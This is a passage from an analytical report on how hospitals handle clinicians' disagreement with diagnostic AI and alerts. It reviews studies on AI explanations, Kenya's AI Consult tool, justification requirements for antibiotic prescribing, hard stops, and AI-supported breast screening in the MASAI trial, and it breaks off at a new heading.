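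Two features of the study give reason to discount that result. The heatmap session came last, after the readers had seen every mammogram twice. The researchers also created the errors by altering the AI's grade. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it may have helped readers notice an error by showing a bright patch over a lump that the AI had supposedly graded as less suspicious. A real AI error would seldom produce this contradiction, because the same mistake would usually affect both the grade and the heatmap.

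A larger experiment with chest X-rays suggests the opposite. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes how 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI. For some cases the AI drew a box around the suspicious area (a "local explanation"), and for others it showed similar images from earlier patients (a "global explanation"). The physicians could accept, modify or reject the advice.

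When the AI's advice was correct, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%. Whether the advice was correct therefore affected accuracy far more (59 to 69 percentage points) than the type of explanation did (3 to 8 points). The boxes used as local explanations also made physicians, including radiologists, agree with the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right.

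If every correct diagnosis counts equally, the boxes are the better choice on these figures unless the AI is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. No hospital would buy an AI with that overall error rate. But an override rule applies when the doctor and the AI disagree, and in those cases the AI can be wrong almost that often, as it was on the scans taken after stroke treatment. An explanation that improves accuracy across all patients could therefore still do little to improve it in disputed cases.

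Written explanations have not clearly helped either. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with an AI prediction alone and by 17.7% when a language model added an explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. With explanations, the physicians' confidence did better match whether they were right. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one.

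A hospital that requires doctors to read the AI's reasons therefore can't assume that the requirement is a safeguard. It would need to test its particular display of those reasons on cases the AI gets wrong, preferably using errors the AI actually made.

### Showing a recommendation or only information

Another option is to show the doctor the information the AI has gathered about the patient but not its conclusion. This seems to respect her autonomy more, since she has no answer to defer to. Two recent experiments compared more and less directive displays, but both concern treatment, one in emergencies, so they provide only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

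Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six American health systems on simulated cases of badly injured children. The participants had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support in some cases, a summary of the patient's information in others, and a summary with a recommendation in the rest. The researchers simulated the AI and made some of its recommendations wrong.

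Participants made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but results with the two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendation caused the improvement. Some participants liked having something to check their decisions against, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

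*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 228 American critical care physicians. The physicians decided how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers chose complicated cases, on which their AI tended to perform badly. They randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice and withheld the AI in one case to measure unaided performance. Five sepsis experts had graded every possible treatment beforehand.

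| What the physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of options to avoid. No group differed significantly from unaided physicians, so the table is not evidence that the AI helped. The physicians did surprisingly well with a recommendation that was usually poor.

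Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to pick a neighbouring treatment, such as one with slightly more or less fluid, and these adjusted plans were often much better. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think again. One of them, explaining the extra time spent on a patient, wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

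A display that leaves more of the reasoning to the doctor doesn't necessarily help her reason better. Several physicians who saw multiple options found it confusing that the AI suggested opposing treatments with similar confidence. The result may not apply to screening clinics, though, because a physician can partly follow the AI's advice on fluids, but a radiologist who must either recall a woman or dismiss her has no intermediate option.

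### AI Consult, from a button to a compulsory alert

Clinics in Kenya have tried both AI on request and compulsory alerts in ordinary care. Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training plus an internship and often have no senior doctor to consult.

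The first version, introduced in February 2024, was a button. The clinician pressed it and chose one of four prompts, and the system sent parts of the patient's record to a language model for comments (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and gave 85 of the responses one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. But the auditors found many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct, usable feedback.

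The second version, from January 2025, needs no button. It checks the record whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the patient's main complaint, the diagnosis or the medications, and responds with a colour:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

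Yellow is therefore voluntary use, and red is compulsory acknowledgement.

Korom and colleagues describe how much the effect of an alert depended on its timing. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could also set off another check on the clinician's unfinished note, producing a string of pointless pop-ups.

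The threshold for a red alert also mattered, because clinicians might start to ignore the alerts if the team set it too low. The team kept red alerts for missing vital signs but became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because filling all of them would have changed the clinics' way of working too much.

Comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of requiring clinicians to look at the AI's output, because Penda also changed the display and the timing, and later encouraged clinicians more actively to use the tool. Both large evaluations that followed compare the second version with having no AI Consult. None of the experiments described so far, in Kenya or elsewhere, randomly assigned clinicians to compulsory or optional viewing of the same AI output.

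In the 2025 evaluation, Korom and colleagues compared visits to clinicians who had AI Consult with visits to clinicians who did not, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits. Among patients reached by telephone afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

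The share of visits in the AI group that started with a red response fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues think this shows that clinicians were improving their own practice. Some clinicians may also have learned what to write in the record to avoid a pop-up.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The tool was almost identical to the one in the 2025 evaluation, though the paper does not make clear whether clinicians still had to acknowledge red alerts. Clinicians could accept, modify or disregard the advice, and the researchers added no incentives to follow it.

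An expert panel reviewed 2,000 of the records. The odds that it rated the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failures included return visits with unresolved symptoms, emergency referrals and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

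The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The better ratings for diagnosis are weaker evidence of a benefit than they look, because the panel judged clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more complete ones.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decisions unjustified in 716 cases. At least 484 of these decisions came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least in part, because only 232 cases involved outright rejection. Most of these clinicians had presumably followed only part of a sound recommendation. This complicates any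 rule that makes clinicians explain their overrides, because the rule would have to specify whether partly following the advice counts as an override.

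## Rules that require a reason or another person's approval to disagree

Requiring clinicians to give a written reason for dismissing an AI flag can reduce overrides in two ways. It can make them reconsider, as when a radiologist starts typing her reason and realizes she does not have a good one. It can also discourage a radiologist who has an excellent reason, because she resents the typing or does not want her disagreement on file in case the flag turns out to be right. In the threshold model, reconsidering changes p, her estimate of the risk, while the typing and the worry about the record raise k, the override cost.

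A fall in overrides doesn't tell a hospital which of these has happened. Suppose its radiologists dismiss 100 flags a month, 30 of them wrongly, and a new rule cuts dismissals to 60. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Wrong dismissals | Correct dismissals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| After, if the rule makes radiologists think again | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| After, if it only makes dismissal tiresome | 18 | 42 | 60 |

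If having to fill in the form makes radiologists reconsider, most of the dismissals it prevents would have been mistakes. If they are only avoiding the form, correct and mistaken dismissals fall by the same proportion, and 28 healthy patients a month go for follow-up they don't need.

To fill in a table like this, the hospital would have to find out which of the flagged patients had the disease. An experiment with three groups of clinicians could separate the causes further. The first group would write a reason. The second would retype a meaningless sentence of the same length, which takes as long but prompts no thought. The third would write reasons that nobody else could read, which removes the effect of knowing that others might read them. Switching the rule off after a year would also help show whether clinicians had learned something, because those who had should keep doing better without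 it.

Much of the evidence on requiring reasons or approval comes from rule-based alerts, which fire when a patient's record meets fixed conditions, such as listing two drugs that interact. These alerts concern prescribing and test ordering more than diagnosis.

### Explaining an antibiotic prescription

Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections, so antibiotics seldom help, but American clinicians often prescribe them anyway. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, set out a trial of three ways to change this among primary care doctors and advanced practice nurses. One of the three, accountable justification, works like this:

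1. The clinician orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis such as a common cold, acute bronchitis or influenza.
2. An alert appears with a short summary of the guideline for that diagnosis.
3. If she cancels the order, nothing more happens. If she still wants it, the alert asks her to tick a box and write her reason in her own words. There is no menu of ready-made reasons.
4. The alert warns her that other clinicians will be able to read the reason in the patient's record. If she leaves the field empty, the record will read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".

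The alert does not appear for patients with certain chronic illnesses, since the guideline may not apply to them. The clinician can always prescribe despite the alert, so it is a soft stop.

Reflection plays a small part in the designers' explanation of why this should work. They suspected that teaching campaigns had achieved little because many clinicians already knew the guidelines. They wanted the alert to remind clinicians of what the profession expects, expose their choices to colleagues, and require extra work only when they prescribed. They also expected clinicians to fear regret, since people tend to regret a bad outcome more when they acted than when they did nothing. All of this raises k, except the reminder of the guideline, which might change a clinician's mind about the patient.

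A pilot at one Chicago clinic did not detect an effect of accountable justification. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned 28 clinicians to different combinations of accountable justification, a list of alternative treatments, and monthly emails comparing each clinician with the clinic's lowest prescribers. The odds of prescribing an antibiotic for a diagnosis that doesn't call for one were almost the same with the justification alert as without it (odds ratio 0.98). But the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the pilot could have missed a large effect in either direction.

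Prescribing for these diagnoses still fell across the clinic's 28 clinicians, from 24.7% of visits in the year before the trial to 5.2% during it. It also fell among the four who received none of the interventions. The researchers suggest that the clinicians changed because they knew they were being watched, or because they talked to colleagues in other groups. If being watched caused the drop, then observation alone can greatly change what doctors do, even when they have no form to fill in.

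The main trial avoided some of these problems by randomising whole practices, so that colleagues in the same building received the same interventions. Daniella Meeker and her colleagues followed 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. In control practices, where clinicians received only some teaching on the guidelines, inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.1% to 13.1% of visits. In practices with accountable justification, it fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, a drop about seven percentage points larger than in the control practices. Peer comparison reduced it by about five additional points, and the list of alternatives made no reliable difference.

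In a commentary, the American Academy of Family Physicians took the result as a sign that peer pressure changes clinical decisions more than information does. This fits the finding that the two interventions that worked both involved colleagues. But the justification alert also took time to answer, which may have contributed to its effect. The trial couldn't separate the two explanations because it had no group that typed justifications that no one else would see.

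In the year after the researchers switched the interventions off, inappropriate prescribing rose again in the practices that had required justifications, and the researchers advised institutions to consider keeping such measures in place long term. The rise suggests that writing reasons did not teach clinicians a lasting lesson, though they may still have been reflecting while the alert was in front of them.

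Some patients may have gone without an antibiotic they needed. 2 Minute Medicine's *Behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription* reports a modest rise in return visits at practices that combined justification with peer comparison.

A less obvious risk is that clinicians will change the diagnosis they record. The alert depends on the diagnosis entered, so a clinician can avoid it by recording one that justifies the drug, such as pneumonia. The pilot's researchers looked for this and saw no sign of it. Similarly, if a hospital made radiologists explain every dismissed lung nodule, some might write "indeterminate, suggest follow-up" about nodules they privately considered harmless. The hospital would then record a less honest diagnosis as agreement with the AI.

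The antibiotic trials show that requiring a reason that colleagues can see can change what clinicians do. It is much less certain that this change would help patients when the alert comes from diagnostic AI. For a patient with an ordinary cold, the guideline is almost always right, so nearly every antibiotic the alert prevents is a gain. An AI flag that contradicts the radiologist can be wrong two times in three, as it was on the scans taken after stroke treatment, and a rule that suppresses disagreement would then suppress many correct diagnoses. The antibiotic alert also reduced prescriptions by making clinicians justify them. A rule that makes clinicians justify dismissing an AI flag would presumably lead to more scans, biopsies and admissions.

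### What clinicians write when they have to give a reason

Hospitals can use override reasons to audit decisions or improve the software only if clinicians write something informative. Clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Riyadh rarely did. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million rule-based drug alerts from June 2015 to December 2017. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them. For each override, the system prompted them to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and then offered a free-text box.

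For 37.7% of overrides, the menu entry was "no overridden reason selected". For another 43.4%, it was "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. Physicians used the text box in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Some of what they typed was intelligible, such as "DR DECISOON", but 68% was meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Two assessors checked 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. That figure probably understates how often the physicians were right, because the sample took roughly equal numbers of most types of alert. About four in five of all alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and 86.5% of the sampled overrides of those alerts were appropriate. Weighting each type by its frequency gives about 86%, although this estimate rests on only 37 duplicate-drug alerts. Inappropriate overrides were concentrated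 in the rare allergy alerts. For newly recorded allergies, the assessors considered only 43% of overrides appropriate.

Most of the decisions were good, but the recorded reasons had little value. An auditor could not have told from them which allergy overrides put patients at risk and which of the thousands were harmless.

The number of alerts greatly affects how well physicians explain their overrides. The two hospitals' system produced about 4,700 alerts a day, and more than three for every drug ordered for inpatients. A physician who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose could set off several duplicate warnings for one sensible prescription. A diagnostic AI tool that gives one output per scan would interrupt far less often, so radiologists might well write better reasons for disagreeing with it.

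Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a rarer alert, which fired 1,243 times in a year across 15 American primary care clinics. It recommended drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and the doctor had to accept it, defer it or pick a reason for overriding it. (The paper calls this a hard stop, but a doctor could pass it alone by responding, which makes it a soft stop.)

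Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts. In almost nine out of ten overrides, they chose as their reason a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These plans were sensible, because the alert appeared when the doctor opened the chart, usually before she could do any of these things. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

The 98 free-text comments were much better than those from Riyadh. Some doctors wrote that the patient had previously reacted severely to the recommended drug, had excellent readings at home, or had a specialist managing the condition. This kind of information justifies an override, and the people who maintain the software could use it. Other comments were complaints about the interruption, and one contained only the letter "x".

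Doctors could also get around the kidney alert by choosing "remind me next visit", which did not require a reason. They chose it for 14.6% of alerts, and in a tenth of those cases they deferred again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have been short of time or may have been using the button as a workaround. Anyone writing a rule that requires a reason for disagreeing needs to specify whether deferring counts as disagreement.

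The alert still worked. In its trial, doctors who saw it took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the group that didn't, and their patients' blood pressure fell more. Many of them apparently overrode the alert and then ordered the treatment elsewhere in the record, so a hospital that judged the rule by its override rate would have considered it a failure.

At least four patients seem to have received prescriptions by mistake. The drug order was already ticked in the alert, so accepting it took less effort than explaining a refusal. One patient noticed an unfamiliar blood pressure drug on a visit summary, and the doctor replied that it may have been a misunderstanding. The software's records don't distinguish mistaken acceptances from considered ones, and a diagnostic rule that requires reasons only when clinicians disagree would have the same problem.

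### Whether clinicians were right to override

The quality of overrides varies widely across hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts.

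Part of this spread must come from differences in alert quality, since an override is more likely to be right when the alert is poor. Requiring a reason for every override in a hospital would therefore make clinicians explain many good decisions to catch a few bad ones. Only five of the studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. That supports asking for reasons where the software is usually right and a mistake is dangerous.

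The judgements also depended partly on the reasons clinicians gave. "Will monitor" was among the most common, and reviewers could accept it if it fitted their criteria and the guidelines, but its value depends on whether anyone did the monitoring. Reasons for overriding diagnostic AI are easier to check, at least when they refer to something visible. A radiologist's "unchanged since last year", for example, can be checked against the earlier scan. It is harder to establish whether the override was correct, because finding out what a dismissed shadow was may take a biopsy or two years of follow-up, whereas a pharmacist can usually look up whether two drugs interact.

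### Hard stops and telephone calls

A hard stop makes disagreement much more difficult, because the clinician can't get past it without finding and persuading a pharmacist, a laboratory technician or another doctor.

Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested something close to this at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. Their alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a "nearly hard stop" or to the existing practice, which Penn Medicine describes as an intervention by pharmacists. They counted a response as the desired one if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

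Clinicians gave that response to 57.2% of alerts with the nearly hard stop (111 of 194) and to 13.5% in the control group (20 of 148). But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, the antibiotic in two cases and warfarin in the other two.

If clinicians in the hard-stop group would otherwise have behaved like the controls, the alert changed about 85 orders, or roughly 21 for each delay. The trial measured orders rather than bleeds, so it can't show whether those changes prevented enough serious bleeds to justify the delays. Its main measure also couldn't detect the harm, because it counted giving up on a drug that the patient urgently needed as the desired response.

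Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) take a milder view of the delays in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, describing them as unintended consequences without a detrimental outcome. Of the 69 studies of prescribing alerts they reviewed, 58 reported better prescribing. The proportion was lower among randomised trials (eight of 13) than among the other studies (50 of 56). Most of the studies fell short on quality, and few measured patient outcomes. Strom himself said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable case was a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

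Laboratories have had less trouble with hard stops. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Gary Procop and his colleagues introduced for more than 1,200 tests. Physicians had to telephone the laboratory to repeat any of them. They called about only 3% of the blocked orders, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. That figure does not account for the time physicians spent on the telephone.

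*Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing* reports that providers at another academic hospital, who could click past duplicate-test warnings, overrode more than 95% of them. The hospital replaced the warnings with automatic cancellation. The two hospitals differed in other ways, but the telephone call probably explains at least part of the gap between 95% and 3%.

Laboratories can also tell the doctor why they refused a test. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* describes a university hospital that automatically rejected repeat tests of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous months, if they came within 60 days of the last one. The doctor received the date and result of the last test, with advice to call the laboratory if the case was special. The number of tests fell by 15.8%.

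None of these figures shows how many of the abandoned tests patients needed. Still, the case for blocking duplicates is strong, because the computer can confirm that the test has already been done, and a needless repeat has little benefit. An AI flag on a head scan, by contrast, can be wrong about whether there is a bleed. If a hospital blocked every normal report that the AI disputed, about one in eight patients without a bleed could have to wait for a second doctor, based on the false-alarm rate in the prospective head CT study. That wait might be long overnight in a full emergency department, and it would also delay patients with real emergencies.

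However, a person who approves a diagnosis may contribute more than someone who approves a drug order. The laboratory technician who takes a physician's call usually knows less about the patient than the physician does, but a second radiologist can look at the same scan and form her own opinion. Her approval therefore adds evidence as well as effort.

Horng and colleagues tried a gentler approach in a Boston emergency department. When a clinician was about to order something already ordered for the patient during that visit, a red outline appeared around its checkbox, which the clinician didn't have to dismiss or explain. Unintentional duplicate orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and by about 40% for imaging, with no reliable change for drugs. The study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, and it counted only duplicates that somebody later cancelled, which were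 presumably unwanted. Showing clinicians the relevant information as they place an order may therefore be enough to prevent honest oversights. It would have less effect on a radiologist who has seen the AI's mark and disagrees with it.

### Approval and discipline at work

Approval rules can also follow a hospital's hierarchy. If a nurse thinks an algorithm has wrongly identified sepsis, but only a doctor may cancel the alert, how hard it is for her to override it depends on whether a doctor is free and how the doctor reacts to being interrupted. Doctors keep control over their own diagnoses under such a rule and gain some control over nurses' diagnoses.

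Politicians and unions say such rules exist and that staff face punishment for breaking them. *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025), a press release for a bill to protect staff who override AI, claims that health workers are "often unable to override AI decisions" or can face sanctions for doing so. In it, the president of National Nurses United accuses health care corporations of replacing nurses' judgement with AI, and the president of the American Federation of Teachers, which also represents health workers, warns against using AI to fill staffing shortages.

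The release names no hospital, algorithm or punished worker, so it is evidence of what a senator and the unions believe or want the public to believe. A documented case would need evidence such as a written policy, a disciplinary letter or a nurse's account with the employer's reply. It would also need to show whether the hospital punished the nurse for disagreeing with software or for ignoring a deteriorating patient, since an alert could have been on the screen in either case.

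The threat of punishment could change decisions even if nobody is ever punished. A nurse who believes she might lose her job for an override has a high k whether or not her employer has ever dismissed anyone. The claims may therefore be partly self-fulfilling, and a hospital that doesn't punish honest disagreement has a reason to put that in writing.

### Simulated psychologists

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) tested the effect of making diagnostic AI harder to override, using simulated psychologists. The AI estimated the severity of depression and post-traumatic stress from 276 recorded interviews, and a program decided whether to accept each estimate, move it up or down, or defer. Across 480,000 simulated decisions, adding a confirmation step to overrides raised acceptance of the AI's estimates by 22.9 percentage points.

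The result follows largely from how the researchers wrote the program. It assigns each possible action a probability and draws one at random. When the confirmation step is on, the program changes any drawn override whose probability is below a set threshold into an acceptance. Acceptance was therefore almost certain to rise, and the size of the rise depends on the threshold the researchers chose.

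They also report that the extra step adds little time, with 95% of decisions taking less than about 139 milliseconds, but no psychologist can review an interview that quickly. The simulation may be useful for checking that a dashboard records decisions properly before real clinicians use it, but it does not show how people respond when overriding the AI is made harder. Higher acceptance also does not mean better diagnosis, which would depend on whether the AI was right when the simulated psychologists gave way.

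### Overrides as training data

Hospitals could also collect disagreements to improve the AI. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose training the system on overrides, treating each one as an expert's statement that another action would have been better. They work for a company called Altitude and developed the idea while deploying software for managing chronic disease. They have not yet published tests of its predictions.

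Their proposal depends on knowing why the clinician disagreed, and they distinguish five kinds of override:

- Context: she knows something about the patient that the system doesn't, such as that he has stopped taking his tablets.
- Judgement: she has the same information and reaches a different conclusion.
- Workflow: she agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools to act now.
- Protocol: a local rule requires something else.
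- Capability: she lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

The right response to a refusal depends on the reason for it. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care clinicians refuse to start a recommended heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it. These clinicians need training, but a system that treated every refusal as a judgement against the drug would learn to stop recommending a good treatment.

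Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so Singh and colleagues would infer the type from patterns in the data. Requiring clinicians to give a reason could supply the labels directly. The kidney-disease comments suggest that doctors will sometimes write down useful context, and the Riyadh records show the effect of prompting them too often. But few clinicians would write "I don't know how to do this" in a record that a manager can read, especially since the proposed system also estimates each clinician's capability and its designers mention analysis for supervisors.

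A penalty for disagreeing would also corrupt the training data. If a clinician recalls a flagged patient only to avoid the penalty, the system records that she agreed with the flag. An AI trained on such records would not learn to raise fewer doubtful flags, because the records would show that clinicians agreed with them.

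## Recall and second-opinion rules in breast screening

Breast screening programmes had rules for settling disagreements long before AI. In most European programmes, two people examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a practice called double reading, and arbitration settles the cases on which they disagree. A programme that adds AI has to decide how to treat the AI's flags. A flag could count as a reader's vote, prompt another look or come with an instruction to recall the woman.

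### Double reading and arbitration

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, describe how this works in Norway without AI:

1. Two radiologists read the mammogram independently and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer).
2. If both give a score of 1 for both breasts, the woman gets a negative result.
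3. If either gives a 2 or higher, the two discuss the images and decide whether to recall her. If they can't agree, they consult a third radiologist.

In some other programmes, the second reader sees the first reader's opinion. Some programmes arbitrate only disagreements, while others, such as Norway's, also discuss images that both readers flagged.

A second reader can catch cancers that the first misses. Among 487,118 Norwegian women, screening found 3,024 cancers, and in 23% of these one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal. But most flags from a single radiologist are false alarms, and consensus discussions dismissed about three-quarters of these flags (27,008 of 35,818).

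Some of the dismissals were mistakes. Of the 30,242 women whom radiologists discussed and dismissed, 117 developed an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. That is only about one in 260, but the odds were 2.4 times those of women whom both readers had cleared. So radiologists who dismiss most of an AI's flags may be treating the AI as they treat each other.

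### MASAI: an instruction to recall the riskiest 1%

The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain the rule in the AI group. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined what happened next:

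- With a score of 1 to 9, one radiologist read the images.
- With a score of 10, two radiologists read them.
- If the score was in the highest 1%, the worklist also carried a special flag, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the flag was an obvious false positive.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first without the AI's marks and then with them. They always decided whether to recall the patient, and they could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

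The instruction for the top 1% sets a default action with narrow exceptions, so it is near the strict end of the scale of override rules. In practice it worked more like compulsory viewing, because the radiologists did not treat the exceptions as narrow. Of the first 490 women with the special flag, they recalled 189 and dismissed 301. Lång and colleagues mention no penalty or written explanation for a dismissal, so the override cost k was probably close to zero.

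They recalled 189 women, of whom 136 had cancer. The first analysis came too early to tell how many of the other 301 had cancer, and so whether they were right not to recall those women. If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, recalling all 301 would have been better as long as at least six had cancer.

In the trial's first analysis, which covered about 80,000 women, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, and did 44.3% fewer readings with AI. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates for all 105,915 women as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without.

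Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help women, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers, but it does rule out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

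These results don't isolate the effect of the recall instruction, because the AI group differed from the control group in at least four ways: most images had one reader instead of two, radiologists saw risk scores, they saw marks on the riskier images, and they were given the recall instruction. The number of readings fell because of single reading. The 41 extra cancers in the first analysis could have come from the scores, the marks, the instruction or some mixture. The 136 cancers in the top 1% could include all 41 or none of them, since two radiologists without AI would presumably have spotted many of the 136 anyway.

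The instruction could have caused at most 53 of the 617 false positives in the trial's AI group, because 53 of the women recalled from the top 1% did not have cancer.

In the first analysis the AI had not scored the control group's images, so nobody could tell how radiologists without AI would have handled the riskiest 1%. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that Lång and her colleagues are now running the same software on those images to study its influence on the radiologists. This will help, but it won't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the scores and marks. A programme could do that by showing every radiologist the same AI output and attaching the instruction to a random half of the top 1%. Screening 100,000 women would produce about 1,200 such flags, enough to detect a change of ten percentage points in recall, though probably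 not a change in cancers found.

### Showing radiologists the risk score

The MASAI researchers wanted the scores to sway the radiologists, writing that they meant to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Knowing the risk level should help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how strong such influences can be. Three radiologists double-read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and held consensus discussions, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

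| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, ordinary mix of women | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The list contained far more cancer than a normal screening list, and the radiologists seem to have responded by flagging much more. Using the AI then brought their sensitivity and specificity closer to its own. With it they recalled 71 fewer healthy women, but they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found only 16 that they had missed without it.

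The consensus discussion didn't correct this shift, perhaps because the radiologists taking part also had the AI's output. A second human opinion is less independent when both readers have seen the same score. The experiment was small, though, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms to compare, so it is better evidence of the direction of the AI's influence than of its size in a real programme.

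Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false positive rate in MASAI as a sign that the AI had caused no harmful automation bias. This is weak evidence, because they expected the scores to influence radiologists in opposite directions on low-risk and high-risk images. The overall rate could stay the same if false positives fell in one group and rose in the other. The work on the control images should settle the question.

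### ScreenTrustCAD: a flag that forces a discussion

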